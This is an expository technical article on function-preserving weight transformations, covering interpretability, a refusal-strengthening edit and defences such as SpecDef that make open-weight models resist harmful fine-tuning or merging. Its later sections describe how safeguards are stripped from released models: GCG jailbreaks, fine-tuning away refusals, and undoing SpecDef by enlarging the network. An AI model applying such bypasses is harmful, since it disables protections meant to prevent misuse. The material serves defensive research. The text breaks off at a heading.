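| Activation function | Allowed change before the function | Resulting change in the activations |
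|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | Reordering | The same reordering |
| GELU | Reordering | The same reordering |
| ReLU | Reordering; positive factors | The same reordering and factors |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) | Reordering; positive factors | The same reordering and factors |
| Bell curve | Reordering; sign flips | The same reordering, with no sign flips |
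| Power, xᵈ | Reordering; non-zero factors | The same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if every allowed change to a ReLU layer maps a finite list of directions onto itself, the list can contain only the axes of individual neurons, pointing forwards or backwards. Such a list describes all the equivalent networks equally well. It can't include the direction halfway between two neurons, because rescaling one of them by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on tilts that direction to a new position each time, and a finite list can't hold them all. They conjecture that this result may justify the practice of interpreting ReLU neurons individually.

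The conjecture depends on the scaling factors. A GELU layer allows only reordering, and reordering also maps the set of all halfway directions onto itself, so this argument does not single out GELU neurons. The argument also can't show that a neuron's axis corresponds to anything a person would recognise, which has to be tested by experiment.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues counted how many neurons in an image classifier matched a concept from a fixed list. They then rotated the recorded activations of one layer and counted again. The further they rotated them, the fewer coordinates matched a concept, although the rotated activations contained exactly the same information. This was evidence that the neurons' own axes have some special connection to human concepts.

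Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers, rotation again reduced the number of matches. In a ResNet-50 that they had trained without ReLU at that point, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, it rose. These results fit the conjecture, since without an activation function the surrounding weights can compensate for a rotation. However, the two networks without ReLU had far fewer matching neurons before rotation, so there were fewer matches to lose. The test also compared ReLU only with no activation function, so it provides no evidence about the smooth activation functions that language models use.

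They also tested how closely neurons correspond between networks. They connected the early layers of one small classifier to the late layers of another, trained separately. At the join, they could only reorder the neurons and multiply each one's activation by a positive factor. The original networks were 91% accurate, and the combined networks lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. With an unrestricted linear map at the join, the combined networks lost almost no accuracy. Separately trained networks therefore have partly matching neurons, but some of what they share is spread across combinations of neurons. Researchers have also found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason interest has moved to feature dictionaries.

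### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

The outliers that make large transformers hard to compress stay in the same few coordinates of the residual stream, even though no activation function acts on the stream and one would therefore expect its coordinates to be interchangeable with any rotated set. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced outliers.

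As a measure they used kurtosis, which for coordinates that average zero is

kurtosis = (average of x⁴) / (average of x²)²

If features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Making one coordinate in 1,280 twenty times its typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

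LayerNorm treats coordinates individually to some extent, so Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not. The outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's weights to test whether its computations relied on the original coordinates, perhaps because of rounding. The loss stayed at about 3.02. They also trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These learned as well as usual, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

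This left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts each weight's update separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

Caples and Neuhaus later tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With gradient descent, it stayed at about 3, although reaching the same loss took around 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence for small models, but it does not explain how Adam produces the effect.

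The outliers thus lie on particular axes because of how the model was trained, and a rotation can move them off those axes without changing any output, as QuaRot does for compression. The direction in which an outlier points may still affect the model's computation. That direction remains after a rotation but is spread over many coordinates, so a researcher who inspects coordinates one by one will no longer notice it.

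### Transformations that make a network easier to read

Researchers also use equivalent weights to make models easier to study. TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's open-source interpretability library, normally rewrites a model's weights while loading them. For models with LayerNorm, it merges the gains, the biases and the subtraction of the average into the neighbouring weights, much as SliceGPT does, so the coordinates of the residual stream always average zero. It moves the bias of each head's values into the attention layer's output bias, which works because a head's attention proportions always add up to 1. It also shifts the scores for all next words by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers can then see what each component contributes without having to allow for these details.

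Subtracting the average from a vector of activations can't be undone, because it turns both (4, 2, 0) and (5, 3, 1) into (2, 0, −2). A probe whose weights add up to zero gives the same reading before and after, but any other probe may have relied on the average, which no new weights can recover. A tool fitted to a model in one library can therefore fail on the same model in another if only one of the libraries subtracts the average, even though both produce the same text.

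A more ambitious idea is to find coordinates that don't depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights one starts from. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks are hard to interpret partly because many of their parameters are redundant. They identify several sources of redundancy. A layer's activations may occupy only some directions, or some directions may not affect the output. Two ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs, so one can mix them as if there were no ReLU.

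Their interaction basis removes redundancy of the first two kinds. They first rotate and rescale the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same typical size, dropping any direction along which the activations never vary. They then rotate again to line up the axes with the directions that affect the network's output most and least, and drop those with no effect. Finally, they multiply each coordinate by the strength of its effect. For the ReLU neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, the new coordinate is 2 × 3 = 6. It is also 6 for the rescaled version, which has an activation of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.3.

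The same thing happens when any invertible matrix R changes h to Rh. The first step removes everything about R except a rotation. The directions that affect the output rotate in the same way, so the second step undoes the rotation. The coordinates end up identical apart from their signs, unless two directions have exactly equal effects.

Coordinates that do not depend on the choice of weights might still be hard to interpret. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compared a version of these coordinates based on effects on the next layer, instead of the final output, with principal component analysis, which orders directions only by how much the activations vary. They built a graph of how strongly each coordinate influences those in the next layer, then deleted the weakest links for as long as the network kept its accuracy.

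The method isolated directions relevant to the computation better than principal components did in two small networks: a transformer trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In the image classifier, these directions also interacted with fewer others. In two language models, GPT-2 small and a model with about a million weights trained on children's stories, the links between features remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

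One possible reason is that the method can find at most as many features as there are coordinates, whereas sparse autoencoders assume there are more. The same group's earlier paper had suggested that a better method might need a larger set of directions. It is reasonable to require that an interpretation not depend on the choice of weights, but so far meeting that requirement has not been enough to produce a good interpretation.

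### Interpretations with unrestricted maps

If a network stores information in a complicated nonlinear form, a map more flexible than a linear one could find it. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that placing no limit on the map's flexibility causes problems.

One method tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. For example, the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names recur, then uses that order to choose the answer. To test this, a researcher trains a reversible map φ that is supposed to separate the recorded order from everything else in the activations. The researcher then computes φ(h) for two such texts, copies the part that should contain the order from one to the other, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and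 lets the network continue. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ is unrestricted, a perfect map exists between practically any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still lead to every output. The proof builds φ from complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which amounts to extreme overfitting.

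Such maps can also be learned. On the task with the names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialized language models that could not do the task. They also worked for small trained models that had never learned it. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the relevant information had become harder to reach there. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared. A finding about where information is located in a network can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

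Testing on new data helps expose maps that merely fit the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps failed, so the overfitting was easy to detect in this case. Sutter and colleagues leave open how to balance flexibility against accuracy in general.

The linear maps in these experiments were orthogonal matrices. A search over all orthogonal matrices can compensate for a rotation of the network's activations, so the best result stays the same. The search can't fully compensate for uneven rescaling, which may leave two perpendicular groups of directions no longer perpendicular. Researchers who apply this method to rescaled neurons should check whether their result depends on the scale.

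### Whether a change of basis can remove a concept

An invertible change of basis A cannot delete a dangerous concept from a model's activations, such as the knowledge it needs to explain how to make a poison. For every linear probe w on the old activations, the probe A⁻ᵀw gives the same reading on the new ones. If a linear probe could detect the concept with 95% accuracy before the change, another can do so afterwards. Nonlinear probes can also keep their accuracy by applying A⁻¹ first. The model's later layers can still use the concept exactly as before, because the compensation in the weights accounts for the change.

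Deleting information requires a matrix that is not invertible. Suppose A maps some direction u to zero. Then A maps h and h + u to the same vector, so the later layers produce the same output for both. If the transformation preserves all outputs, the original network must already have given the same output for both. An exact transformation can therefore delete only information that the later layers don't use, such as the average that TransformerLens subtracts, so it can't delete knowledge that shapes the model's answers.

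A change of basis can still make a careless search miss a concept. Suppose a neuron carries a value with a variance of 1, and a researcher fits a linear probe that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times its squared weight. The probe's readings are 91% of the true value. If the neuron's activation shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the same procedure gives readings of only 0.1%. An accurate reading would now need a weight of 100, and the penalty on that weight would far outweigh the reduction in error. Scaling every neuron to the same variance before fitting the probe solves the problem. A concept can't be hidden this way in the residual stream, because a rotation preserves the lengths of vectors.

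### Scaling without compensation

The simplest way to change how a model handles harmful requests is to rescale some weights without compensating for it elsewhere, so that the model's outputs change. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) did this in *From Detection to Refusal* with parts of language models that seem to be involved in refusing.

Chu and colleagues first compared prompts that differ in one word, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb and to build a model. Some attention heads shift their attention to the harmful word, and they call these harmful detection heads. To find refusal heads and safety neurons, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream between refusals and helpful answers, then selected the heads and neurons whose additions to the stream point most strongly in that direction. The exact transformations known for models with RMSNorm would not affect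 this selection, apart from the order of the components. When these transformations change the weights inside a component, its attention proportions and additions to the stream stay the same. When they rotate the whole stream, the additions and the refusal direction rotate together.

Swapping the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt tested whether those heads influence the refusal heads. In five of the six models, replacing the harmful version's output with the harmless one's closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. In Llama 3 8B it closed less than 1%, so refusal in that model seems to depend on other routes as well.

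The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplies those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. Halving the same heads' value weights would have cancelled the doubling exactly, but the edit leaves those weights unchanged, so the selected components have more influence on the model's response. Chu and colleagues tested each edited model with a new run of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table's accuracy column averages the models' results on four standard tests, and all figures are percentages before and after the edit.

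| Model | Safe replies under attack | Refusals of borderline but harmless requests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 → 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 | 70.6 → 69.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 → 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 | 63.6 → 60.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 → 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 | 71.7 → 69.8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 10 → 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 | 61.3 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 → 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 | 72.7 → 68.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 → 89 | 26.1 → 35.9 | 67.4 → 65.8 |

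The paper's summary reports an average gain of 26.5 percentage points in safe replies and a 1.7% loss of accuracy. Averaging the results for the individual models gives slightly larger figures, 27.5 and 2.0 points. Chu and colleagues call the changes in refusals of harmless requests marginal, which seems too generous, since the rate rose in five of the six models and by almost 17 points in Mistral. The edit also made Llama 2 worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 11.6 to 18.4.

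Scaling more components does not always make a model safer. Against a stronger attack, doubling the heads alone raised Llama 3's rate of safe replies from 14% to 89%, but strengthening the neurons as well reduced it to 27%. The gains are still large for a method that needs no training, but they come from changing the function the model computes. Chu and colleagues did not examine how later fine-tuning affects the edited components.

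## Making released weights resist harmful fine-tuning

A developer can strengthen a model's refusals before releasing it, as Chu and colleagues did, but anyone who downloads the weights can train those refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten specially written examples undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Llama-2. OpenAI can inspect the examples that people upload to its fine-tuning service, but nobody supervises the training of a downloaded model. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

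Most existing defences try to make harmful fine-tuning harder by changing how the model is trained. Some try to make it forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning). Others expose it to simulated attacks or remove dangerous texts from its training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Casper estimates that carefully selecting the training data improves resistance about tenfold, but he says current techniques still withstand only a few dozen steps (weight updates) of adversarial fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

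All these defences change the function the model computes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested whether a function-preserving transformation could protect a model instead. Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), keeps the outputs the same but increases the curvature of the loss so much that further training breaks the model. They also proved that a capable attacker can undo it.

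### Stretching a matrix and cancelling the stretch

SpecDef starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation:

W = UΣVᵀ

Vᵀ and U are the rotations, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which are the stretch factors, from largest to smallest. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a factor α. This turns Σ into a new diagonal matrix Σ̃, and the weights become UΣ̃Vᵀ. Directly after them, SpecDef inserts an extra layer with the weights

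UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Multiplying the two matrices gives UΣΣ̃⁻¹UᵀUΣ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ, because UᵀU = I. There is no activation function between them, so the network computes the same function as before.

The matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Its singular values are 2 and 1, and both rotations are the identity. Multiplying the larger singular value by α = 1,000 changes the matrix to diag(2000, 1), and the inserted layer is diag(0.001, 1). The input (1, 1) becomes (2000, 1) and then (2, 1), which is also the original matrix's output.

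SpecDef needs no data or training. Applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds. The inserted layers make the model larger, and applying SpecDef to every layer can double its size.

The paper's theorem also allows the compensation to be merged into an existing layer on the other side of an activation function such as ReLU. This is wrong in general, because Godfrey and colleagues showed that only reorderings and positive scalings of individual neurons can pass through ReLU, and the directions that SpecDef stretches usually mix several neurons. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments because they use inserted layers.

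### How a large singular value raises curvature

In the example above, suppose the first input is 1 and training adds 0.001 to one weight. Adding it to the 2 in the original matrix changes the first output from 2 to 2.001. Adding it to the 0.001 in the inserted layer changes the output from 2 to 4. As in the one-neuron network, the same small change to a weight now has a much larger effect on the loss.

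Rosati and colleagues looked for a general rule linking singular values to curvature. The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, so they derived a lower limit for its largest singular value, which is the size of the strongest curvature in any direction. They divide the Hessian into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices. The whole Hessian's largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block. Many blocks are a product ABC in which B is a weight matrix, while A and C depend on the activations and the rest of the network. For such a block, the theorem gives

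σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ₁(B) · σ_s(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value and σ_r its r-th largest, and r and s can be whichever values give the highest limit. The cosines measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches line up with those of the next. With everything else fixed, multiplying σ₁(B) by 1,000 multiplies the limit by 1,000. If the directions don't overlap at all, the limit is zero and guarantees nothing. SpecDef therefore stretches several directions in each matrix, which improves the chance that some of them line up.

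Whether SpecDef raises curvature depends on the block of the Hessian. In a chain of single-weight layers with output w₃·c·w₂·w₁·x, suppose w₂ is multiplied by α and c is divided by α to compensate. The mixed second derivative of the output with respect to w₁ and w₃ is c·w₂·x, which stays the same because the two changes cancel. With respect to w₁ and c, it is w₃·w₂·x, which grows by a factor of α. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the equivalent of w₁ and w₃, so it does not establish that SpecDef raises curvature. The numerical check uses the equivalent of w₁ and c, where the curvature does increase.

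That check covered tiny networks with random weights. The table gives averages over 30 of them. In the attention layer, Rosati and colleagues enlarged the singular value directly, without compensating for the change.

| Largest singular value of the chosen matrix | ReLU network: lower limit | ReLU network: measured | Attention layer: lower limit | Attention layer: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
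| 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 37 | 75 | 30 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 309 | 580 | 261 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 | 1,470 | 3,518 | 1,616 | 7,624 |

These figures describe the curvature of the network's output. Rosati and colleagues argue that the loss has this curvature too while the model still fits the harmful data badly, but concede that another term can dominate near the end of training. That term depends on the output's gradient, which SpecDef also enlarges, so its dominance is unlikely to make training easy again. In the one-neuron network, this term accounted for all of the curvature, c² + 1/c².

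### Why ordinary learning rates diverge

In a bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by

1 − learning rate × curvature

Suppose the curvature is 2 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single step reaches the minimum in the first direction and goes halfway to it in the second. If the larger curvature rises to 2,000, a step at the same learning rate overshoots the minimum in that direction and lands 999 times as far away on the other side, and the next step multiplies the distance by 999 again.

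Any learning rate above 2/2,000 = 0.001 diverges in this way. A rate of 0.0005 is stable, but then the distance in the gentler direction takes about 1,400 steps to halve, where it previously took one. For smooth bowl-shaped losses, the best method that uses only gradients can guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum after about

√(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps, where L is at least the largest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Plain gradient descent has a weaker guarantee, in which the number of steps grows with L². These formulas say how many steps are enough in the worst case, not how many a particular model needs, so the case for SpecDef rests mainly on experiments.

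Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training. One is to trap the model in a bad minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. The other is to move the weights far from those the attacker wants, but a pretrained model usually starts close to them, and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work. They therefore focused on curvature. Many language models learn almost nothing at learning rates below 10⁻⁶, so enough curvature to make training diverge at every higher rate should prevent fine-tuning altogether. This suggests starting with an α of about a million, although smaller values were often enough in the experiments.

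### Relearning hazardous biology

The main test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights (identified in the paper as both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct). The unlearning method ELM had already reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from about 50% to 20%. SpecDef then multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by α.

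The simulated attacker fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 such questions, and Rosati and colleagues tested the model on 255 others. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps. They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At lower rates, the attack never reached the target accuracy, even without a defence, and higher rates broke the undefended model.

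The table compares several defences. RepNoise and RMU disturb the model's activations on harmful text, TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and GradDiff raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low elsewhere. Deep Ignorance is a separate model whose developers removed hazardous texts from its training data. The last three columns show the average number of steps the model took to pass 60% accuracy at each learning rate, or its final accuracy if it never did.

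| Defence | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached (47%) | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Not reached (44%) | 70 | 50 |
| Deep Ignorance | 41% | – | Not reached (48%) | 126 |
| ELM and SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20% | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

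TAR looks strong at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the attacker chooses the rate, and fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ restored the knowledge in 66 steps. Every earlier defence failed at some ordinary learning rate. With SpecDef, perplexity had doubled by the first check, after 10 steps, in all three runs at every rate, and accuracy was 17% to 20%, no better than guessing. SpecDef was almost as effective without any unlearning beforehand, so the unlearning method, ELM, does not explain the result.

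SpecDef had almost no effect on the model before fine-tuning, as one would expect of a function-preserving transformation. With α at 1,000, 100,000 and a billion, Rosati and colleagues measured these changes:

| Test | α = 1,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
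| Winogrande (working out what pronouns refer to) | 0.0 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| ARC (school science) | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### Small multipliers can help the attacker

A weak version of SpecDef can be worse than no defense for a model that refuses harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on harmful questions and answers until an automatic classifier rated more than 60% of its replies as harmful. The table gives the average number of steps before each run stopped, with the final share of harmful replies in brackets.

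| Learning rate | α = 1 (no change) | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 (62%) | 33 (67%), some runs diverged | 13 (62%), some runs diverged | 10 (4%), all diverged |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 (75%) | 10 (25%), some runs diverged | 10 (16%), all diverged | 10 (3%), all diverged |

At the lower rate, α = 1,000 cut the average run to about a ninth of its length without reliably breaking the model. The classifier sometimes rates garbled text as harmful, which may inflate the figures for runs that diverged. But SpecDef also made harmful replies common in fewer steps in a model already defended with RepNoise, where no run diverged. After 2,597 steps at the lower rate, 10% of that model's replies were harmful. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, 71% were harmful after 40 steps.

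The same thing happened in the one-neuron example, where one step of Adam took the rescaled network almost exactly to its target but the original only about a fifth of the way. A moderate increase in curvature makes each step achieve more, but a large increase makes each step overshoot. SpecDef protects a model only when α is large enough for overshooting to outweigh the faster progress at every learning rate an attacker might use.

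### A larger model and image generators

The next test used GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says gpt-oss is apparently the only frontier open-weight release whose developer reported testing adversarial fine-tuning before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. That result concerns what the model can be trained to do. Its refusals are easier to remove, and Rosati and colleagues removed them in as few as 70 steps.

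They fine-tuned this model with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Without SpecDef, the share of harmful replies passed 60% after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the average run took only 16 steps and ended with 67% harmful replies, so the defence again made training faster. With α = 10,000, every run diverged within 10 steps.

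The image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates pictures from text. Researchers had removed its ability to produce nudity, and the simulated attacker tried to restore that ability with LoRA. The table shows how many of about 200 images a detector flagged as containing nudity. IMMA is an earlier defence for image models.

| Model | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| Ability removed, before the attack | 32 |
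| No defence, after the attack | 119 |
| IMMA, after the attack | 62 |
| SpecDef in one layer, α = 1,000, after the attack | 124 |
| SpecDef in all 48 cross-attention matrices, α = 10,000, after the attack | 0 |

The last figure is lower than before the attack, so the training probably broke the model rather than just failing to teach it. In a similar test, the attacker tried to restore a deleted Van Gogh style. With α = 10,000 in all 48 matrices, SpecDef prevented this at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁶ the pictures were about as close to Van Gogh's style as an undefended model's. With α = 1 billion, the model produced only black images at every rate tested. Applying SpecDef took 20 seconds, compared with almost six minutes for IMMA.

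### Optimisers that take curvature into account

Rosati and colleagues repeated the biology test with three optimisers that estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to match, which might let them get around SpecDef. Muon was the most successful. With α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it reached the target in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 for the model without SpecDef, but with α = 100,000 all its runs diverged. AdaHessian failed consistently from α = 10,000 and Sophia from α = 1,000.

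The proposed explanation is that these methods correct for the curvature at the current weights, but SpecDef also makes the curvature change quickly from one point to the next, so the optimiser's estimate is out of date by the time it has taken its step. In a small network trained to separate two intertwined spirals, none of six optimisers exceeded 65% accuracy after SpecDef, including those that used the full Hessian. Without SpecDef, the best reached 84%, but two of the six, including Newton's method, reached only about 62%.

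### When a broken model counts as a success

In all these tests, a run that breaks the model counts as a success for the defence. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker wants a model that works. But the attacker still has the original file and can try again with other settings, which takes only computing time. Runs also stop as soon as perplexity doubles, when the model is badly damaged but not necessarily useless. Rosati and colleagues expect further training to damage it more. The black images and the biology scores support this expectation at high α, but the results at lower values are mixed and harder to interpret.

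SpecDef blocks training on any data, so a hospital that tried to adapt the model to its medical records would also see training diverge. The hospital might also be unable to compress the model by rounding its weights. When Rosati and colleagues tested rounding as a possible attack, the protected model became numerically unstable, because the rounded numbers have to cover both the enlarged values and the tiny ones that compensate for them. They suggest that future versions could stretch only the directions that matter for harmful data, but they have not built one.

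### What it costs to undo

The paper's limit theorem concerns an attacker who knows that someone has raised the curvature. Let M be the largest singular value of any of the network's weight matrices. The attacker can reduce M to its k-th root, without changing the outputs, by making the network about k times as large. For example, if M is a million, tripling the network's size reduces M to 100.

This arithmetic favours the attacker, because squaring α from a million to a trillion takes the defender no extra effort but only doubles the size of the network the attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues confirmed the pattern on the unlearned Llama model with SpecDef in a single layer. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the biology knowledge in 80 steps.

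| α | Extra layers the attacker needed | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 1 million | 2 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 30 |

Protecting every layer means an attacker needs more memory and time. Without the defence, SmolLM2-360M, a small model with about 360 million weights, lost its refusals within 10 steps of fine-tuning. Applying SpecDef to all layers more than doubled the model's size, and undoing it then took about four times as many weights again for α = 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The paper gives these figures for the tenfold case, but the increase in memory fits the sixfold case better. In either case, the attack would fit on a good gaming graphics card.

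An informed attacker needs even less effort than this. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef does not hide the inserted layers, and that someone who recognises them can reverse the change directly. They did not try to disguise the layers, because the limit theorem would also apply to a disguised version.

The paper also proves that, with inputs of limited size and ordinary activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Another method of raising curvature would therefore run into the same problem. The paper extends this conclusion to every defence that works by lengthening harmful training, but the proof does not go that far. The paper's appendix finds that the earlier defences leave the singular values close to those of the base model, never above about 15. These defences seem to work by making the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful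 training has to follow. The theorem does not rule out this approach, but a mild increase in curvature was enough to undo most of these defences. RepNoise had kept the model below the target for 510 steps, but after the increase it failed in 26.

### Safety without an adversary, security against one

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety from security. They define safety as protection when nobody is trying to defeat it. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may accidentally weaken its refusals, or a training process may unintentionally reward unsafe behaviour. Security is protection against someone who wants the harmful model and will adapt to the defence. They recommend SpecDef only for safety, and present their limit theorem as proof that controlling the speed of training cannot provide security.

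SpecDef would stop the company from accidentally removing the refusals, but only by stopping it from fine-tuning the model at all, which weakens the safety case for the method. It suits a developer who wants people to run a model without modifying it and who mainly worries about users with little technical knowledge.

The delay is probably too short to stop anyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker can also skip training, because harmful prompts work as well as they did before. Removing the refusal direction doesn't require gradient steps either, and SpecDef leaves that direction unchanged because it cancels its change before anything reaches the residual stream. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests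 other defences, including TAR, against this kind of attack and finds them vulnerable, though an added safeguard called ART made TAR more resistant.

An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented the method as a lock that would prevent training on any task. The 2026 paper keeps the method but treats its limits as a main result. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues are still pursuing a lock in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. They use distillation, which generally means training one network to imitate another. Imitation normally matches the original outputs only approximately, so this kind of lock would lose SpecDef's exactness.

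Rosati and colleagues instead look for security in hardware that checks what software is running and in encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights. With either, users would no longer hold weights they can freely modify.

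## Making fine-tuned models fail when merged

Someone who downloads a model can also merge it with another model by combining their weights, without any training. If both models began as copies of the same base model, the merged model can often do what either could. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts nearly 30,000 merged models, and that merging two small image classifiers took less than two seconds. A company that publishes a fine-tuned model may not want competitors to copy its skills this way. Merging with a harmful model could also weaken a model's refusals. Two defences, PaRaMS and MergeLock, change a model's weights without changing its outputs, so that merging it with another model fails.

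The simplest way to merge two models is to average each weight with its counterpart. Task arithmetic, a widely used alternative, adds both models' differences from the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ[(θ₁ − θ_base) + (θ₂ − θ_base)]

If a weight is 2 in the base model, 2.3 in one fine-tuned copy and 1.9 in the other, merging them with λ = 1 gives 2.2. Using λ = 0.5 gives 2.1, the average of the two copies.

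### Why two equivalent networks can have a useless average

Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. An input of 5 activates only the first neuron and an input of −5 only the second, so the output is 5 in both cases. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes both incoming weights 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

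Rescaling causes the same problem. The ReLU neuron with weights 2 and 3 and its rescaled version with weights 20 and 0.3 both turn an input of 1 into 6. Their average has weights 11 and 1.65, which turn the same input into 18.15.

Networks trained from different random starting weights usually have their neurons in different orders, so averaging their weights works badly. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so models fine-tuned from the same base keep its neuron order and can be merged directly.

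### Aligning networks before averaging

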